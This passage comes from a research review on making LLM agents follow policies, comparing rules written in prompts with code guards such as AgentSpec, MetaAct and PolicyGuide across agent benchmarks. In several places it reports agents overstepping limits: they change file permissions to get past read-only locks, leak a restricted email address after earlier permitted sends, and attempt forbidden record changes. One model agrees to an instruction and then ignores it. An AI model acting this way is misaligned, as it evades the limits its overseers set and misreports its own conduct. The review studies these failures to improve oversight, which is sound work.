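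*PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) addresses the related problem of written policies that are ambiguous or incomplete. Most memory systems treat the policy as correct, so they reinforce behaviour that follows its wording but not what the company requires. These systems almost never succeeded in tests designed around policies like these. PolicyBank instead uses corrections from tests before deployment to revise its interpretation of the policy for each tool. It closed up to 82% of the gap between the agent and a human who knew the true requirements. The agent writes the revised rules, but it still needs corrections that reflect what the company wants.

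### Inspecting and changing trained rules

A list of lessons is easy to correct even if a model wrote it. Zhao and colleagues point out that users can read, change or remove a harmful lesson, which is difficult with a fine-tuned model. Zhang, Hu and colleagues add that an organisation that has to delete information for legal reasons can do so by removing an entry.

Liu and colleagues' own tests show that rules trained into a model are hard to change through the prompt. They trained Qwen3-32B on policies with three nested conditions, then gave it new rules in the prompt. The trained model succeeded 25% of the time when the new rules changed part of the policy, and only 5% when they replaced it completely. The original model, with the policy in its prompt, succeeded 53% of the time. If a company changed its refund policy, a trained agent could therefore keep applying the old one.

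Asking the trained model about its rules didn't work well either. On questions about the policy, the original model scored 76 out of 100 with the document in its prompt. The trained model scored 59 after 1,000 worked examples and 13 after 30,000, although its success rate on the tasks rose from 16% to 47%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the later training teaches solutions to particular tasks instead of an understanding of the policy. If so, a model's description of its rules is a poor guide to how it will act.

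Because each policy has its own identifier, a developer could keep versions apart by training a revised policy under a new identifier. Liu and colleagues found that a model can learn several policies without losing accuracy. But every revision would need new training data and another round of training, whereas editing a prompt takes minutes.

*Cortex* updates a model with less computation by adding a small number of new parameters each time and freezing the earlier ones. After 50 successive updates, a 14-billion-parameter model had kept 89% of the benefit of the new information and nearly all its other abilities. However, these updates were individual facts that Zhang, He and colleagues had chosen to be compatible with one another. Replacing a company policy is harder because the new rule contradicts one the model has already learned.

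## The case for enforcing rules in code

Writing a rule in the prompt or training it into a model's weights makes a forbidden action less likely, but the model can still choose it. Even a small chance of breaking the rule at each step adds up over a long episode. Supporters of guards therefore want code outside the model to enforce the rule, so that the model cannot carry out a forbidden action. If the guard is correct, the chance of breaking the rule is zero, however many steps the episode has.

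Guards are also easier to test than prompt instructions. Code returns the same result for the same input, so a developer can run a guard over records of old episodes and see which actions it would have blocked. To see the effect of a prompt instruction, the developer has to run the agent again.

Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, measured what enforcement adds when the tasks and the model stay the same. Their agent manages a project, such as choosing a supplier and placing an order, and carries out each step when the user asks for it. It must not repeat finished steps, carry out cancelled ones or start a step too early. Qwen3-235B, running without written reasoning, handled a whole episode correctly 38% of the time when it had only the conversation. The rate rose to 55% with an accurate checklist in the prompt, to 84% with a direct instruction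 at each turn (for example, that the step was already done), and to 98% when a gate also refused wrong steps.

### Masking and rejection

Let A(hₜ) be the set of actions that the environment offers after the history hₜ, and let the guard G(hₜ, a) return 1 if action a may go ahead and 0 if not. The admissible set contains the offered actions that pass the guard:

A_G(hₜ) = {a ∈ A(hₜ) : G(hₜ, a) = 1}

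A program can restrict the agent to this set in two ways. Masking removes the other actions before the model chooses, and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1:

π_G(a | hₜ) = π(a | hₜ) / Σ π(b | hₜ), summing over all b in A_G(hₜ)

Suppose the agent in the apple run is in the middle of the room. The model gives "open fridge 1" a probability of 0.60, "go to fridge 1" 0.30 and "go to countertop 1" 0.10 (invented numbers). A guard that requires the agent to be at the fridge before opening it removes the first action. The other two then have probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, so the agent will probably walk to the fridge.

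With rejection, the model chooses an action before the program checks it. If the action fails the check, the program blocks it and returns a message, such as "go to the fridge before opening it", and the model tries again. Rejection works when the model writes its actions as free text, or when there are too many actions to list. But each refusal requires another call to the model, which may propose the same action again.

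Masking needs no extra call, but it gives the model no feedback on why an action is missing. Raman and colleagues attributed SayCan's many executable but incorrect plans to a lack of feedback. A system can combine the two methods by masking the action and sending the model a message that explains why.

A developer can also build the check into the agent's tools so the agent can't bypass it. Zhou, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *Ontology-to-tools compilation for executable semantic constraint enforcement in LLM agents*, did this for agents that turn chemistry papers into a database of linked facts. Their program generates the tools from a formal description of the field. The agent can add a fact only through these tools, which return an error message if the fact breaks a constraint.

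### Triggers, checks and enforcement

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, introduced a small language for writing guards. Each rule names an event that activates it, one or more conditions to test, and a response if all the conditions are true. This rule stops a household robot from pouring liquid onto things that it could damage:

| Part | Content | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| trigger | pour | run the rule before any "pour" action |
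| check | !is_into_wettable_object | the target is not on a list of things that may get wet |
| enforce | stop | end the task |

If the robot has filled a mug and is about to pour it onto a laptop, the condition is true and the program ends the task. A houseplant is on the list, so the robot can water it. Besides "stop", a rule can make the program ask the user for permission, have a language model reconsider the action, or carry out a different action that the developer chose.

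This one rule covered 96 of the 250 dangerous scenarios in Wang and colleagues' household tests. Without rules, the agent carried out 79% of the dangerous tasks in the worst of the ten categories. With twelve rules, it carried out none in any category, but its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Checking the rules' conditions took about one millisecond, while an average run of the agent took almost ten seconds.

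How well such a rule works depends on the code that checks its condition. The pouring rule blocks pouring into any target that its author forgot to list. If the list omits sinks, the robot can't empty a mug into one, and trying to do so ends the whole task.

### Learning guards from logged runs

MetaAct is a system that writes its own guards from an agent's failures and tests them before use. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MetaAct*, don't let the language model write code. The model fills in a specification with three parts: a type of rule, the details for this task, and a message for the agent when the rule blocks something. A fixed compiler turns the specification into a guard. There are six types of rule, which the paper calls primitives:

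| Primitive | Effect |
|---|---|
| ordered_once | blocks one kind of action until another kind has happened once |
| no_op_repeat | blocks an immediate repeat of an action that changed nothing |
| idempotence_block | blocks an action whose effect has already occurred, and switching back and forth between two actions |
| revisit_block | blocks a return to a place the agent has visited since some chosen action |
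| generic_deref | replaces a vague reference, such as "the substance", with the object that the goal implies |
| relevance_filter | limits one kind of action to objects that the goal text points to |

The main example comes from ScienceWorld, where the agent uses a "focus" command to mark the objects that matter for its experiment. In temperature tasks, it must focus on the thermometer before the object it is measuring. The wrong order can end the episode at once. The model expresses this rule with ordered_once, and a fixed function reads the name of the target from the goal. If the target is a cup of water, the guard works like this:

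| Proposed action | Has the agent focused on the thermometer? | Guard |
|---|---|---|
| focus on water | no | blocks the action and returns the message |
| pick up thermometer | no | passes, because the rule doesn't cover this action |
| focus on thermometer | no | passes |
| focus on water | yes | passes |

MetaAct creates guards separately for each type of task:

1. The language model reads failed and successful runs and proposes a specification.
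2. The compiler checks that the details suit the chosen primitive, and produces the guard.
3. A program replays the guard over the logged runs and records each action it would have blocked.
4. If the guard fails the acceptance test, the model receives examples of useful actions that the guard blocked and wasted steps that it missed. It then proposes another specification, for up to three rounds in total.

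From the second round on, the program compares the best specification so far, the new one and a combination of both, and keeps whichever scores best. The score rewards catching failures and wasted steps, and penalizes false blocks four times as heavily.

The acceptance test has three thresholds. It counts an action as effective if it changed what the agent observed.

| Measure | Definition | Threshold |
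|---|---|---|
| Coverage | share of failed runs in which the guard blocks at least one action | at least 0.30 |
| Effective-action block rate | share of effective actions that the guard blocks, in successful runs and in failed runs with a good enough score | at most 0.15 |
| Block rate in successful runs | how much the guard blocks in successful runs alone | at most 0.10 |

Suppose the log for the thermometer task has five failed runs, and the guard would have blocked a premature focus in three of them. Its coverage is then 0.60. If the guard blocks 2 of the 40 effective actions in the reference runs and no actions in the successful runs, the other two values are 0.05 and 0, and the program accepts the guard.

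The test needs successful runs as well as failures. In an early WebShop experiment, the model was given only failed runs, and its guard wrongly blocked 61.4% of the successful ones. Even with both kinds of run, the effective-action rate can miss a serious error because it averages over actions. For example, a faulty filter might block every use of "focus" in a task that needs it twice. In a run with ten effective actions, the rate is 20% and the guard fails the test. With twenty-five, the rate is 8%, which is under the limit even though no run could succeed with this guard. The threshold for successful runs might catch the error, but Zhao, Wang and colleagues had so few successful ScienceWorld runs that removing this threshold changed nothing.

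Creating the guards took about 21,000 tokens per task type and no new runs in the environment. On ScienceWorld, they cut the share of episodes in which the agent broke the target rules from 70% to zero, whereas putting the same rules in the prompt left it at 70%.

### From a written policy to actions still owed

Company policies often require an action instead of forbidding one, and a guard that only blocks actions can't perform a required one that the agent left out. Bouchekir, Safin and Momcilovic (2026), in *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations*, address this problem in a voice assistant for cars. At the start of a conversation, a language model translates the written policy into rules, some of which a program can execute. For example, when the assistant turns on the air conditioning, it must close every window that is more than 20% open. The executable rule for this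 policy specifies the tool that reads the window positions, the condition "greater than 20", and a template for the command that closes a window.

Before the assistant acts or replies, the program works out what the car's state would be after the proposed actions. It then computes

actions owed = actions the rules require in that state \ (actions already done ∪ actions in the draft)

Suppose the driver's window is 25% open, the passenger's 100%, and the rear windows 0% and 10%. The assistant proposes only to turn on the air conditioning. The program returns two commands, one to close the driver's window and one to close the passenger's. Once the assistant adds them to its draft, no required commands are missing and the draft passes. If the assistant had also proposed opening all four windows to 50%, the program would have required it to close all four, because it applies the rule to the state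 it predicts the proposed commands will produce.

Another 25 checks cover other mistakes, such as using an identifier that no earlier tool result contained, or telling the driver that the assistant has closed the windows when it hasn't and the draft doesn't include the command to close them.

On a hidden test of 30 tasks with three attempts each, the assistant succeeded at least once on 80.0% of tasks, compared with 66.7% for the organisers' baseline. It succeeded on all three attempts on 53.3%, compared with 50.0%, a difference of one task. Each attempt used 362,000 tokens, compared with 82,000 for the baseline, and each turn took 19.2 seconds, compared with 3.2. Bouchekir and colleagues explain that the checks remove errors from a draft, but the model still writes a different draft each time, and the checks catch nothing when no executable rule covers the task. The checks are also less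 strict than a true guard, because the published algorithm releases the last draft after a limited number of revisions even if it still breaks a rule.

A guard on individual actions can also act too late when a policy prescribes a whole procedure. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) addresses this problem in customer service. In the telecom part of tau2-bench, the agent has to diagnose a fault, tell the customer what to do and check the result. It may do all this without changing the company's records, in which case a guard that checks only such changes would never run. More generally, the paper proves that even a perfect guard can keep a procedure valid only if it runs before every action at which the agent could first go wrong.

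The system turns the policy into a graph of steps and branches in advance. Each time the customer writes, a second language model reads the conversation, finds the first step whose condition is still unmet, and sends the agent that step's requirements. Ordinary code stores each request's position in the graph, so the model doesn't have to track it.

The table shows the share of tasks on which a GPT-5.4 agent succeeded in all four attempts. PolicyGuard, an earlier system, uses a language model to check each proposed change to the records against a list of conditions.

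| System | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 46.0% | 59.6% | 19.3% |
| PolicyGuard | 58.0% | 60.5% | 20.2% |
| PolicyGuide | 62.0% | 61.4% | 61.4% |

The large gain is in telecom, where 54% of the policy's requirements concern the order of steps, compared with less than 5% in the other two areas. Checking only the final change achieved almost nothing there. The retail differences are not statistically significant. On a smaller set of telecom tasks, the full system scored 67.5%, compared with 35.0% when the second model worked from the original policy text instead of the graph.

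These results support tracking a procedure in code more than blocking actions. PolicyGuide's verdicts come from a language model, and most of its output is advice. It blocks the first change that the graph doesn't yet allow, but then blocks nothing until the customer's next message, so the agent can make the forbidden change by immediately trying again.

### When guards block the wrong actions

A guard with a wrong rule stops the agent every time, and the agent can't overrule it. *MetaAct* compares AgentSpec and another guard system, OntoGuard, with an unguarded ReAct agent on the same tasks. All three used DeepSeek-V4-flash. TextCraft is a text game about crafting items.

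| System | ALFWorld success | TextCraft success | ScienceWorld score | WebShop score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 85.1% | 66.7% | 27.5 | 21.7 |
| AgentSpec | 33.6% | 23.3% | 37.4 | 0.0 |
| OntoGuard | 29.9% | 78.3% | 34.1 | 9.3 |
| MetaAct | 95.5% | 95.0% | 62.1 | 62.1 |

On ALFWorld, both older guard systems completed fewer than half as many tasks as the agent with no guard. But both did better than ReAct on ScienceWorld, and OntoGuard also did better on TextCraft, so the effect of a guard depends on how well its rules fit the environment.

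The ALFWorld figures call for caution because a competitor produced them. Zhao, Wang and colleagues set up both rival systems, and ran AgentSpec with rules that a language model had written. Wang and colleagues designed AgentSpec to prevent hazards and had never tested it on ALFWorld. The table also isn't evidence for MetaAct's own guards on ALFWorld, because the model failed there so rarely that MetaAct created none. Its ten-point lead over ReAct must therefore come from other parts of the system, which may also have contributed to its lead on the other benchmarks.

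*OntoGuard* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results. It extracts rules from expert runs by counting which actions usually come shortly before others, and adds facts about objects from a public database. Before each action, the program checks that the agent has taken all the required earlier actions and that the object allows the action. With GPT-4, OntoGuard scored 89.6 on ScienceWorld, compared with 34.1 in the competitor's test. The 89.6 takes the best of three runs, and when a fatal mistake made the agent's score negative, it counts the last score before the mistake. ReAct's scores in the two papers are much closer, at 36.4 and 27.5, so the model and the scoring probably explain only part of the gap.

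Even so, Liu, Ren and colleagues' tests show how OntoGuard could fail badly in a new environment. It blocked about 15% of a sample of 200 valid actions from expert runs. In a task about electrical circuits, it blocked correct wirings that didn't appear in the expert runs, and the agent succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 88% for ReAct. The program ends a run as a failure if the agent can't find a permitted action within a fixed number of attempts.

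OntoGuard also reduced execution errors on four ScienceWorld tasks, almost entirely by using general facts about what objects allow. ReAct finished 73.6% of its runs without an execution error and reached the goal in 56.8%. OntoGuard raised these rates to 92.0% and 85.8%. With only the general facts and no expert runs, it still finished 91.0% of runs without an error but reached the goal in only 57.3%. Nearly all the gain in success therefore came from knowing the procedure, which the expert runs supplied.

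*AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) separately tested AgentSpec's expert-written rules on new recordings of agents at work. For agents that run code, the rules caught 97% of the dangerous runs, but 46% of their alarms were false. For household robots, they raised no false alarms but missed 35 of the 52 dangerous runs. Rules written by a language model can be cruder. When Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write a rule against unsafe pouring, the rule banned all pouring, so the robot couldn't water a plant.

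AutoSpec repairs such rules with labelled examples. It finds conditions that separate false alarms from missed dangers, then adds an exception, a further condition or a new branch to the rule. For example, if a rule flags every network connection and most of its false alarms come from software installers, AutoSpec adds an exception for installers. The repaired rules caught every dangerous code run, with 4% false alarms on the code runs. They also caught 49 of the 52 dangerous household runs. But those 52 are all the dangerous runs in the household data, so they probably include runs that AutoSpec had learned from.

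MetaAct's replay test is another remedy. Of the candidate rule sets for ScienceWorld, 8.7% (apparently two of 23) blocked catastrophically. None of the sets that passed the test did, but the agent then had guards for only 16 of the 23 types of task. Of the accepted sets, 18.8% still blocked useful actions to a harmful degree, compared with 26.1% of all candidates. The replay also can't show what an agent would do after a block, because the agent in the logs was never blocked.

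Guards that are sound individually can be too strict when combined. Zhao, Wang and colleagues combined up to about 33 accepted rules. When the rules covered overlapping situations, the share of blocked actions rose from 35% to 51%. In more than a third of those episodes, the guards blocked over half of all actions.

In customer service, guards that prevent violations can also prevent legitimate changes. Kang and colleagues tested ToolGuard, which compiles policies into ordinary code, on the airline tasks. It raised success from 86.5% to 96.9% on tasks where the agent had to refuse a request, but lowered it from 43.3% to 21.2% on tasks where the agent had to make a permitted change. Overall, success on a single attempt fell from 64.0% to 57.5%.

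### What a guard cannot express

Most guards can block an action but can't make the agent take one. In Zhang, Kweon and Han's project tests, the errors that remained with the gate in place were mostly steps the agent should have taken but didn't. Of the 68 omissions they examined, 17 occurred because the agent declined a step although the program had returned an instruction to proceed. In another 35, the gate was at fault because the language model that converted the user's instructions into a list of prerequisites had made a mistake.

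A guard therefore needs an accurate record of the situation. When the researchers deliberately corrupted the record, success fell from 98% to 72% at an average of 0.8 errors per episode, and to 41% at an average of 1.9. Marking one finished step as unfinished, or the reverse, can ruin an episode. The environment's own code always has the true state, but a guard for a household robot or a text game has to infer it from observations.

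The form of the rules is another limit. MetaAct's ordered_once primitive can require the agent to go to the fridge before opening it for the first time. If the agent then walks away, the requirement still counts as met, so the agent can try to open the fridge from across the room. None of the six primitives can express the real precondition, that the agent is at the fridge now. A guard for the apple run would need a belief state like the one in RPMS, or functions like WALL-E's, which read the agent's position.

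A suitable primitive doesn't guarantee a working guard either. In one set of tests, MetaAct produced accepted guards for only 10 of ScienceWorld's 30 task types. Across several runs, 71% of the rejected candidates blocked nothing in the failed episodes. The language model had described what went wrong, but the specification it wrote didn't match the recorded mistake.

Some rules depend on a judgement that code can't make. The in-car program can verify that the assistant asked the driver a question and got a "yes", but it can't determine whether the request was unclear enough to need a question. The assistant succeeded on all three attempts at 70% of the tasks that tested for invented facts or abilities, but at only 40% of those with ambiguous requests.

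Zhang, Kweon and Han found the same limit when they tested their gate on other benchmarks. On the airline tasks, where the policy's conditions are mostly facts in a database, the gate raised the 235-billion-parameter model's success rate from 39% to 54%. It made no difference for a 35-billion-parameter model that rarely attempted forbidden changes. In another benchmark, the agent has to recognize from ordinary text when an action is due. The smaller model succeeded 63% of the time with only the conversation, but 55% of the time with a gate that enforced the same model's judgement, made in a separate call, of what was due. The gate blocked about 22 of the agent's choices per run, and 17 of them were correct.

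## Does stating a rule change what the agent does?

Guards would be unnecessary if agents reliably followed the rules in their prompts, but the evidence on whether they do seems contradictory. Agents completed many more tasks with the written rules of KnowAgent or RPMS than without them. In a test of MetaAct, however, agents broke the rules about as often with them in the prompt as without.

### Tests in which rules raised the success rate

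The full *KnowAgent* system combines written rules with fine-tuning, but one test gave the agent the rules in its prompt without fine-tuning. With a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, a ReAct agent completed 13 of 134 ALFWorld tasks in unfamiliar rooms (9.7%), and an agent with the rules completed 51 (38.1%). In familiar rooms, the rate rose from 13.6% to 30.0%.

This gain is too large to be due to chance, but some of it may come from a better prompt format rather than the rules. Besides stating the rules, the prompt defines each action, includes its own worked examples and makes the model write out its path so far. The ReAct baseline was also unusually weak. With GPT-3.5, it completed 6% of the unfamiliar tasks in this study, compared with 40% in *ExpeL* and 74% in *WALL-E*. The studies may have used different versions of GPT-3.5, but the range suggests that the wording and examples of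 a ReAct prompt affect its results a great deal.

*KnowAgent* also reports how often agents took invalid actions, which break an action rule, and misordered actions, which come at the wrong point in the sequence. Reflexion, the third system in the comparison, retries a task after writing about what went wrong.

| Type of mistake | KnowAgent | ReAct | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid action | 0.35% | 2.08% | 6.87% |
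| Misordered action | 1.23% | 3.54% | 3.87% |

These rates may not show that written rules make actions more executable. They come from the question-answering benchmark HotpotQA, not ALFWorld, and probably describe the fine-tuned system, because the paper marks the prompt-only version with an asterisk and this comparison has none. For HotpotQA, the fine-tuning used only runs without invalid or misordered actions, so training rather than the written rules could have produced the lower rates. On ALFWorld, Qiao and colleagues found at least one invalid action in 45% of KnowAgent's runs in unfamiliar rooms.

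RPMS provides better evidence because Yuan and colleagues kept the instructions, the worked example and the action format the same with and without the rules. They ran Llama 3.1 8B once on each of ALFWorld's 134 unfamiliar tasks. The table shows how many tasks the agent completed with its episodic memory off.

| Type of task | Tasks | Completed without rules | Completed with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
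| Place one object | 24 | 8 | 18 |
| Clean and place | 31 | 9 | 13 |
| Heat and place | 23 | 7 | 12 |
| Cool and place | 21 | 9 | 13 |
| Place two objects | 17 | 5 | 6 |
| Examine under a lamp | 18 | 10 | 6 |
| All | 134 | 48 | 68 |

The agent with rules completed 36 tasks that the agent without them failed, and failed 16 that the other completed. If the rules made no difference, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be 0.008. On ScienceWorld, where the agent used GPT-4, the rules raised the average score over 241 episodes from 44.9 to 51.3, but Yuan and colleagues report no significance test for that gain.

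However, the rules-only agent may have been given more than rules. The sample prompt also lists the object in the agent's hand, the type of task and the next subgoal ("find apple"), none of which the baseline prompt contains. If the rules-only agent also had this information, some of the gain could come from it. In Zhang, Kweon and Han's project-management tests, an accurate checklist alone raised success from 38% to 55%.

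Yuan and colleagues also don't report how many actions the environment rejected, so we can't tell from their results whether the rules improved executability. In the apple run, the environment rejected the agent's first two actions even though the rules were in the prompt. Successful runs took 14.7 steps on average with rules and 14.6 without. If the rules had reduced rejections, successful runs should have been shorter with them, unless the agent with rules was also completing harder tasks.

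The rules changed how the agent failed. Without them, the agent used all fifty steps in each of its 86 failures. With them, it did so in only 27 of 66 failures, and the other 39 ended early after a wrong action. The agent seems to have become more decisive, but not necessarily more careful about preconditions.

### The same rules as text and as a guard

Zhao, Wang and colleagues tested written rules against guards more directly. They gave one agent evidence from failed runs as text, gave another the same evidence as a guard, and gave a third neither. All three had the same model, tasks, action limit and mechanism for learning lessons during the test. The main ScienceWorld rule was the one about focusing on the thermometer first.

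| Measure | No added rules | Rules as text | Rules as a guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld episodes with a violation | 70% | 70% | 0% |
| WebShop episodes with a violation | 40% | 39% | 1% |
| Change in ScienceWorld score | – | −0.15 | +10.15 |
| Change in WebShop score | – | +0.08 or +3.3 | +8.01 |

WebShop has two scores for text because one version of the agent deleted some of its lessons. It deleted any lesson that had been used at least three times and had led to success in less than half of those uses. The agent succeeded on only about 22% of the tasks, so this rule removed good lessons along with bad ones. When the agent kept the original lessons throughout, the gain was 3.3 points instead of 0.08, but that is still too small to distinguish from chance.

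The guarded agent's count of zero violations means little by itself, because Zhao, Wang and colleagues counted violations using the same rules the guard enforced, so the agent could hardly commit one. The count for ScienceWorld also covers only the rules about focusing. Under all the rules, the researchers found 78 apparent violations by the guarded agent, all repeated "look around" commands. They left these out because the rule against repetition was the same in all the conditions. In a separate test with three runs of 60 episodes, 16.7% of the full system's episodes contained a violation, perhaps because MetaAct has no guard for many types of task.

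The unchanged rate for written rules is more informative because the design didn't guarantee it, but the samples are small. The ScienceWorld count seems to cover only 20 episodes, so 70% would be 14 episodes, with a 95% confidence interval of about 48% to 85%. WebShop had 100 episodes in each condition, so the margin of error on the one-point difference is about 14 points either way. The test could therefore have missed a modest effect from written rules, but not one close to the guard's.

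*NOMOS* (2026) avoids the circular count by scoring its guards with a separate, hand-written checker. The guards, which enforce company policies in customer service, reduced violations per change to the company's records 26-fold on airline tasks and 4.5-fold on retail tasks. Of the 40 violations that remained in retail, 21 involved two clauses that the guards did not cover. On the airline tasks, the guards refused 226 attempted changes and let 116 through. The agent still attempted forbidden changes, and the improvement came from blocking them.

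Guards have an advantage over text with more than one model. Zhao, Wang and colleagues repeated the ScienceWorld test with two other models, using 60 episodes for each.

| Model | Guard | Rules as text | No added rules | Guard minus text (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 54.60 | 44.30 | 44.45 | +10.30 (1.15 to 19.83) |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 54.35 | 40.60 | 45.72 | +13.75 (6.43 to 21.92) |
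| Qwen3-8B | 36.73 | 30.90 | 34.77 | +5.83 (−0.77 to 12.93) |

The intervals are wide, and the one for Qwen3-8B includes zero. The last column also combines two effects, because all three models scored lower with the written rules than with no added rules. Qwen3-8B scored only about two points higher with the guard than with no added rules. The other four points of the guard's advantage over the written rules come from the model's lower score with those rules.

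### When the agent reads the rule

On ScienceWorld with GPT-4.1-mini, Zhao, Wang and colleagues also measured the effect of a guard's message separately from the effect of blocking the action. Putting the rules in the prompt from the start left violations largely unchanged and lowered the score by about five points. Sending the agent a message when it broke a rule raised the score by 5.65 points, but some violations remained. Masking the forbidden actions removed the violations, and combining masking with the message raised the score by 8.63 points.

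The message is also text, yet it produced about two thirds of the full gain, so whether a written rule works may depend on when the agent reads it. A rule at the top of the prompt is easier to overlook among the text that follows than a message about the action the agent has just proposed. The message also makes it clear that the rule applies now.

When a guard blocked an action, the agent received the exact rule and had two more attempts. It then complied in 52 of 59 cases (88%) on WebShop, but in only 60 of 171 (35%) on ScienceWorld. Hand-written guards had similar rates (85% and 33%), so poor wording by the model that wrote the rules is unlikely to explain the low compliance on ScienceWorld. The WebShop agent could evidently follow its rules when reminded, even though including them in the prompt from the start had made almost no difference.

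RPMS also did fairly well in Zhao, Wang and colleagues' comparison, which included AgentSpec and OntoGuard. The "Act-only" agent chooses actions without writing out its reasoning.

| System | ALFWorld success | ScienceWorld score | TextCraft success | WebShop score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act-only | 79.9% | 44.3 | 61.7% | 57.6 |
| ReAct | 85.1% | 27.5 | 66.7% | 21.7 |
| RPMS | 94.0% | 46.9 | 75.0% | 61.7 |
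| MetaAct | 95.5% | 62.1 | 95.0% | 62.1 |

RPMS scored higher than ReAct on all four benchmarks. On WebShop it almost matched MetaAct's score and completed slightly more purchases perfectly (29% versus 27%). These results are useful evidence that text affects what an agent does, because they come from researchers with a competing system.

The comparison with ReAct makes RPMS look better than it is, though. On ScienceWorld and WebShop, ReAct scored far below the agent that didn't reason in writing, and RPMS scored only three to four points above that agent. RPMS also has a belief state and an episodic memory, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of its rules.

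### Missing knowledge and disregarded knowledge

The two sets of results would be consistent if written rules mainly helped agents that lacked information. Llama 3.1 8B cannot know in advance that ALFWorld's "heat" command leaves the apple in the agent's hand, so a rule can correct its plan. An agent that focuses on the water first, despite having read the rule about the thermometer, already has the information, so its mistake has a different cause.

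In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, Wu and Gong (2026) tested agents that lacked information they needed to recognize a forbidden action. In one case, a user asks an office assistant to share everything in an onboarding folder with a new engineer. One of the files is restricted to human resources and management, but nothing the assistant can see indicates this. Five models carried out the forbidden action in 95.3% of such cases. With the company's policy in the prompt, the rate fell to 40.7%.

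That is a large effect for text alone. But the models couldn't see which files or recipients were restricted, so they couldn't apply the policy reliably, and some of the improvement probably came from being more cautious in general. An agent needs that information as well as the policy, just as a household agent needs to know where it is before it can apply a rule about opening fridges.

A rule can also settle whether an action is allowed. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, had a language model continue 100 real coding sessions by simulating the user and the computer. In one scenario, the coding agent needed to edit a file that turned out to be read-only. All three models tested sometimes bypassed the lock by changing the file's permissions, and GPT-5.6 Terra did so most often.

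Lim and Neo then repeated the test with an explicit prohibition in the project's instruction file. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped bypassing locks completely, but Kimi K3 still bypassed some. For the first two models, the written rule worked as well as a guard would have in these sessions, although no violations in 100 sessions is compatible with a true rate of about 3%. The locked file already showed that editing was restricted, but the rule removed any doubt about whether a workaround was acceptable.

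In other tests, agents disregarded a rule that they were able to apply. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) studied small models that run on a user's device and decide what information to send to a larger model in the cloud. In two episodes, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had the same rule and received the same request for a restricted email address. It refused when the request followed two questions about room numbers, but sent the address when it had just sent two others that it was allowed to share.

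The rule and the request were identical, so missing knowledge can't explain the difference. The model seems to have continued the pattern of its own earlier actions. Planning agents can have the same problem because their past actions stay in the prompt. By the time a rule applies, the prompt may contain many accepted actions that look like the forbidden one.

An agent can restate a rule correctly and then decide against it. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) tested this with poker, where a program can calculate what a simple rule recommends. The rule compares equity (the estimated chance of winning) with pot odds (the amount needed to stay in, divided by the pot after that amount is added). The player folds if equity is below the pot odds, raises if it is more than 0.05 above them, and calls (matches the current bet) in between.

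In one test, different agents played with different instructions. The table shows how often their decisions matched the rule.

| Model | No guidance | Told to think step by step | Given a decision rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.1% | 61.0% | 54.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 55.9% | 56.9% | 49.3% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 54.7% | 54.4% | 59.9% |

Wang concludes that stating the rule does not reliably improve adherence. But the test is weaker than it looks because the rule in the prompt differed from the scoring rule. The prompt allowed the agent to "call or raise" whenever equity exceeded the pot odds, while the scoring rule required a raise once the gap was large enough. An agent that called with a strong hand could therefore follow the prompt and still be marked wrong.

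A second test corrected this by putting the exact scoring rule in the prompt and requiring the model to write down its equity estimate, the pot odds, the rule and its decision. In one hand, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote an equity of 0.42 and pot odds of 0.167. The rule it had restated required a raise, since 0.42 is well above the threshold of 0.217, but the model called, citing the hand's "marginal strength". About 11% of its decisions contradicted the rule it had restated, although its inputs were accurate enough. All but one of these 218 decisions were too cautious.

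A further instruction to apply the rule mechanically cut such decisions from 13.9% to 6.8%. The model could evidently do the comparison, and more forceful wording made it follow the result more often. DeepSeek-Reasoner contradicted its restated rule in only 3.1% of decisions. Its errors came mostly from close calls or from poor estimates of its chance of winning, which more forceful wording would not fix.

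Telling an agent which actions are allowed doesn't always stop it from trying others. The clearest evidence comes from *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026), whose ALFWorld prompt listed every action the environment would currently accept and told the agent to choose one, so the agent didn't need to work out any preconditions. In the final tests, 11.8% of the agent's turns still contained a correctly formatted action that was not on the list. There is no matching result without the list, so we don't know how much the list helped. But if an agent can ignore an exact list of allowed actions, a general rule about preconditions is unlikely to prevent every rejected action.

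### Rules that help and rules that get in the way

The kind of rule may matter as much as what the agent knows. Most of the RPMS manual helps the agent do what it is already trying to do, with information such as where food is usually kept and which step follows heating. MetaAct's thermometer rule instead delays an action that seems to lead straight to the goal, so it may look like an obstacle to the agent.

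The kind of rule could explain why written rules raised the ScienceWorld score in one study and not in the other. The RPMS prompt for boiling water gives a six-step procedure and a warning about focusing on the wrong object. A procedure gives the agent a next step, whereas after a rule against an action the agent still has to find an alternative. The studies also used different models and sets of tasks, so this explanation remains an inference.

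*The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) tested whether six models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, followed instructions about how to carry out a task. When told to, they almost always kept an audit trail (97%), but they rarely masked private data (4%) and never opened files one at a time if a tool could process them all together. In all ten of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to read the files individually and then used the batch tool anyway.

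When Shin removed the tool that made the shortcut possible, compliance with the file-reading instruction rose from 0% to 75%. The models could follow the instruction in most cases, but used an easier method when one was available. Removing the tool works like masking. These are old models, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones. The variation between tasks is more useful, because it shows that an agent's compliance with one instruction is a poor predictor of its compliance with another.

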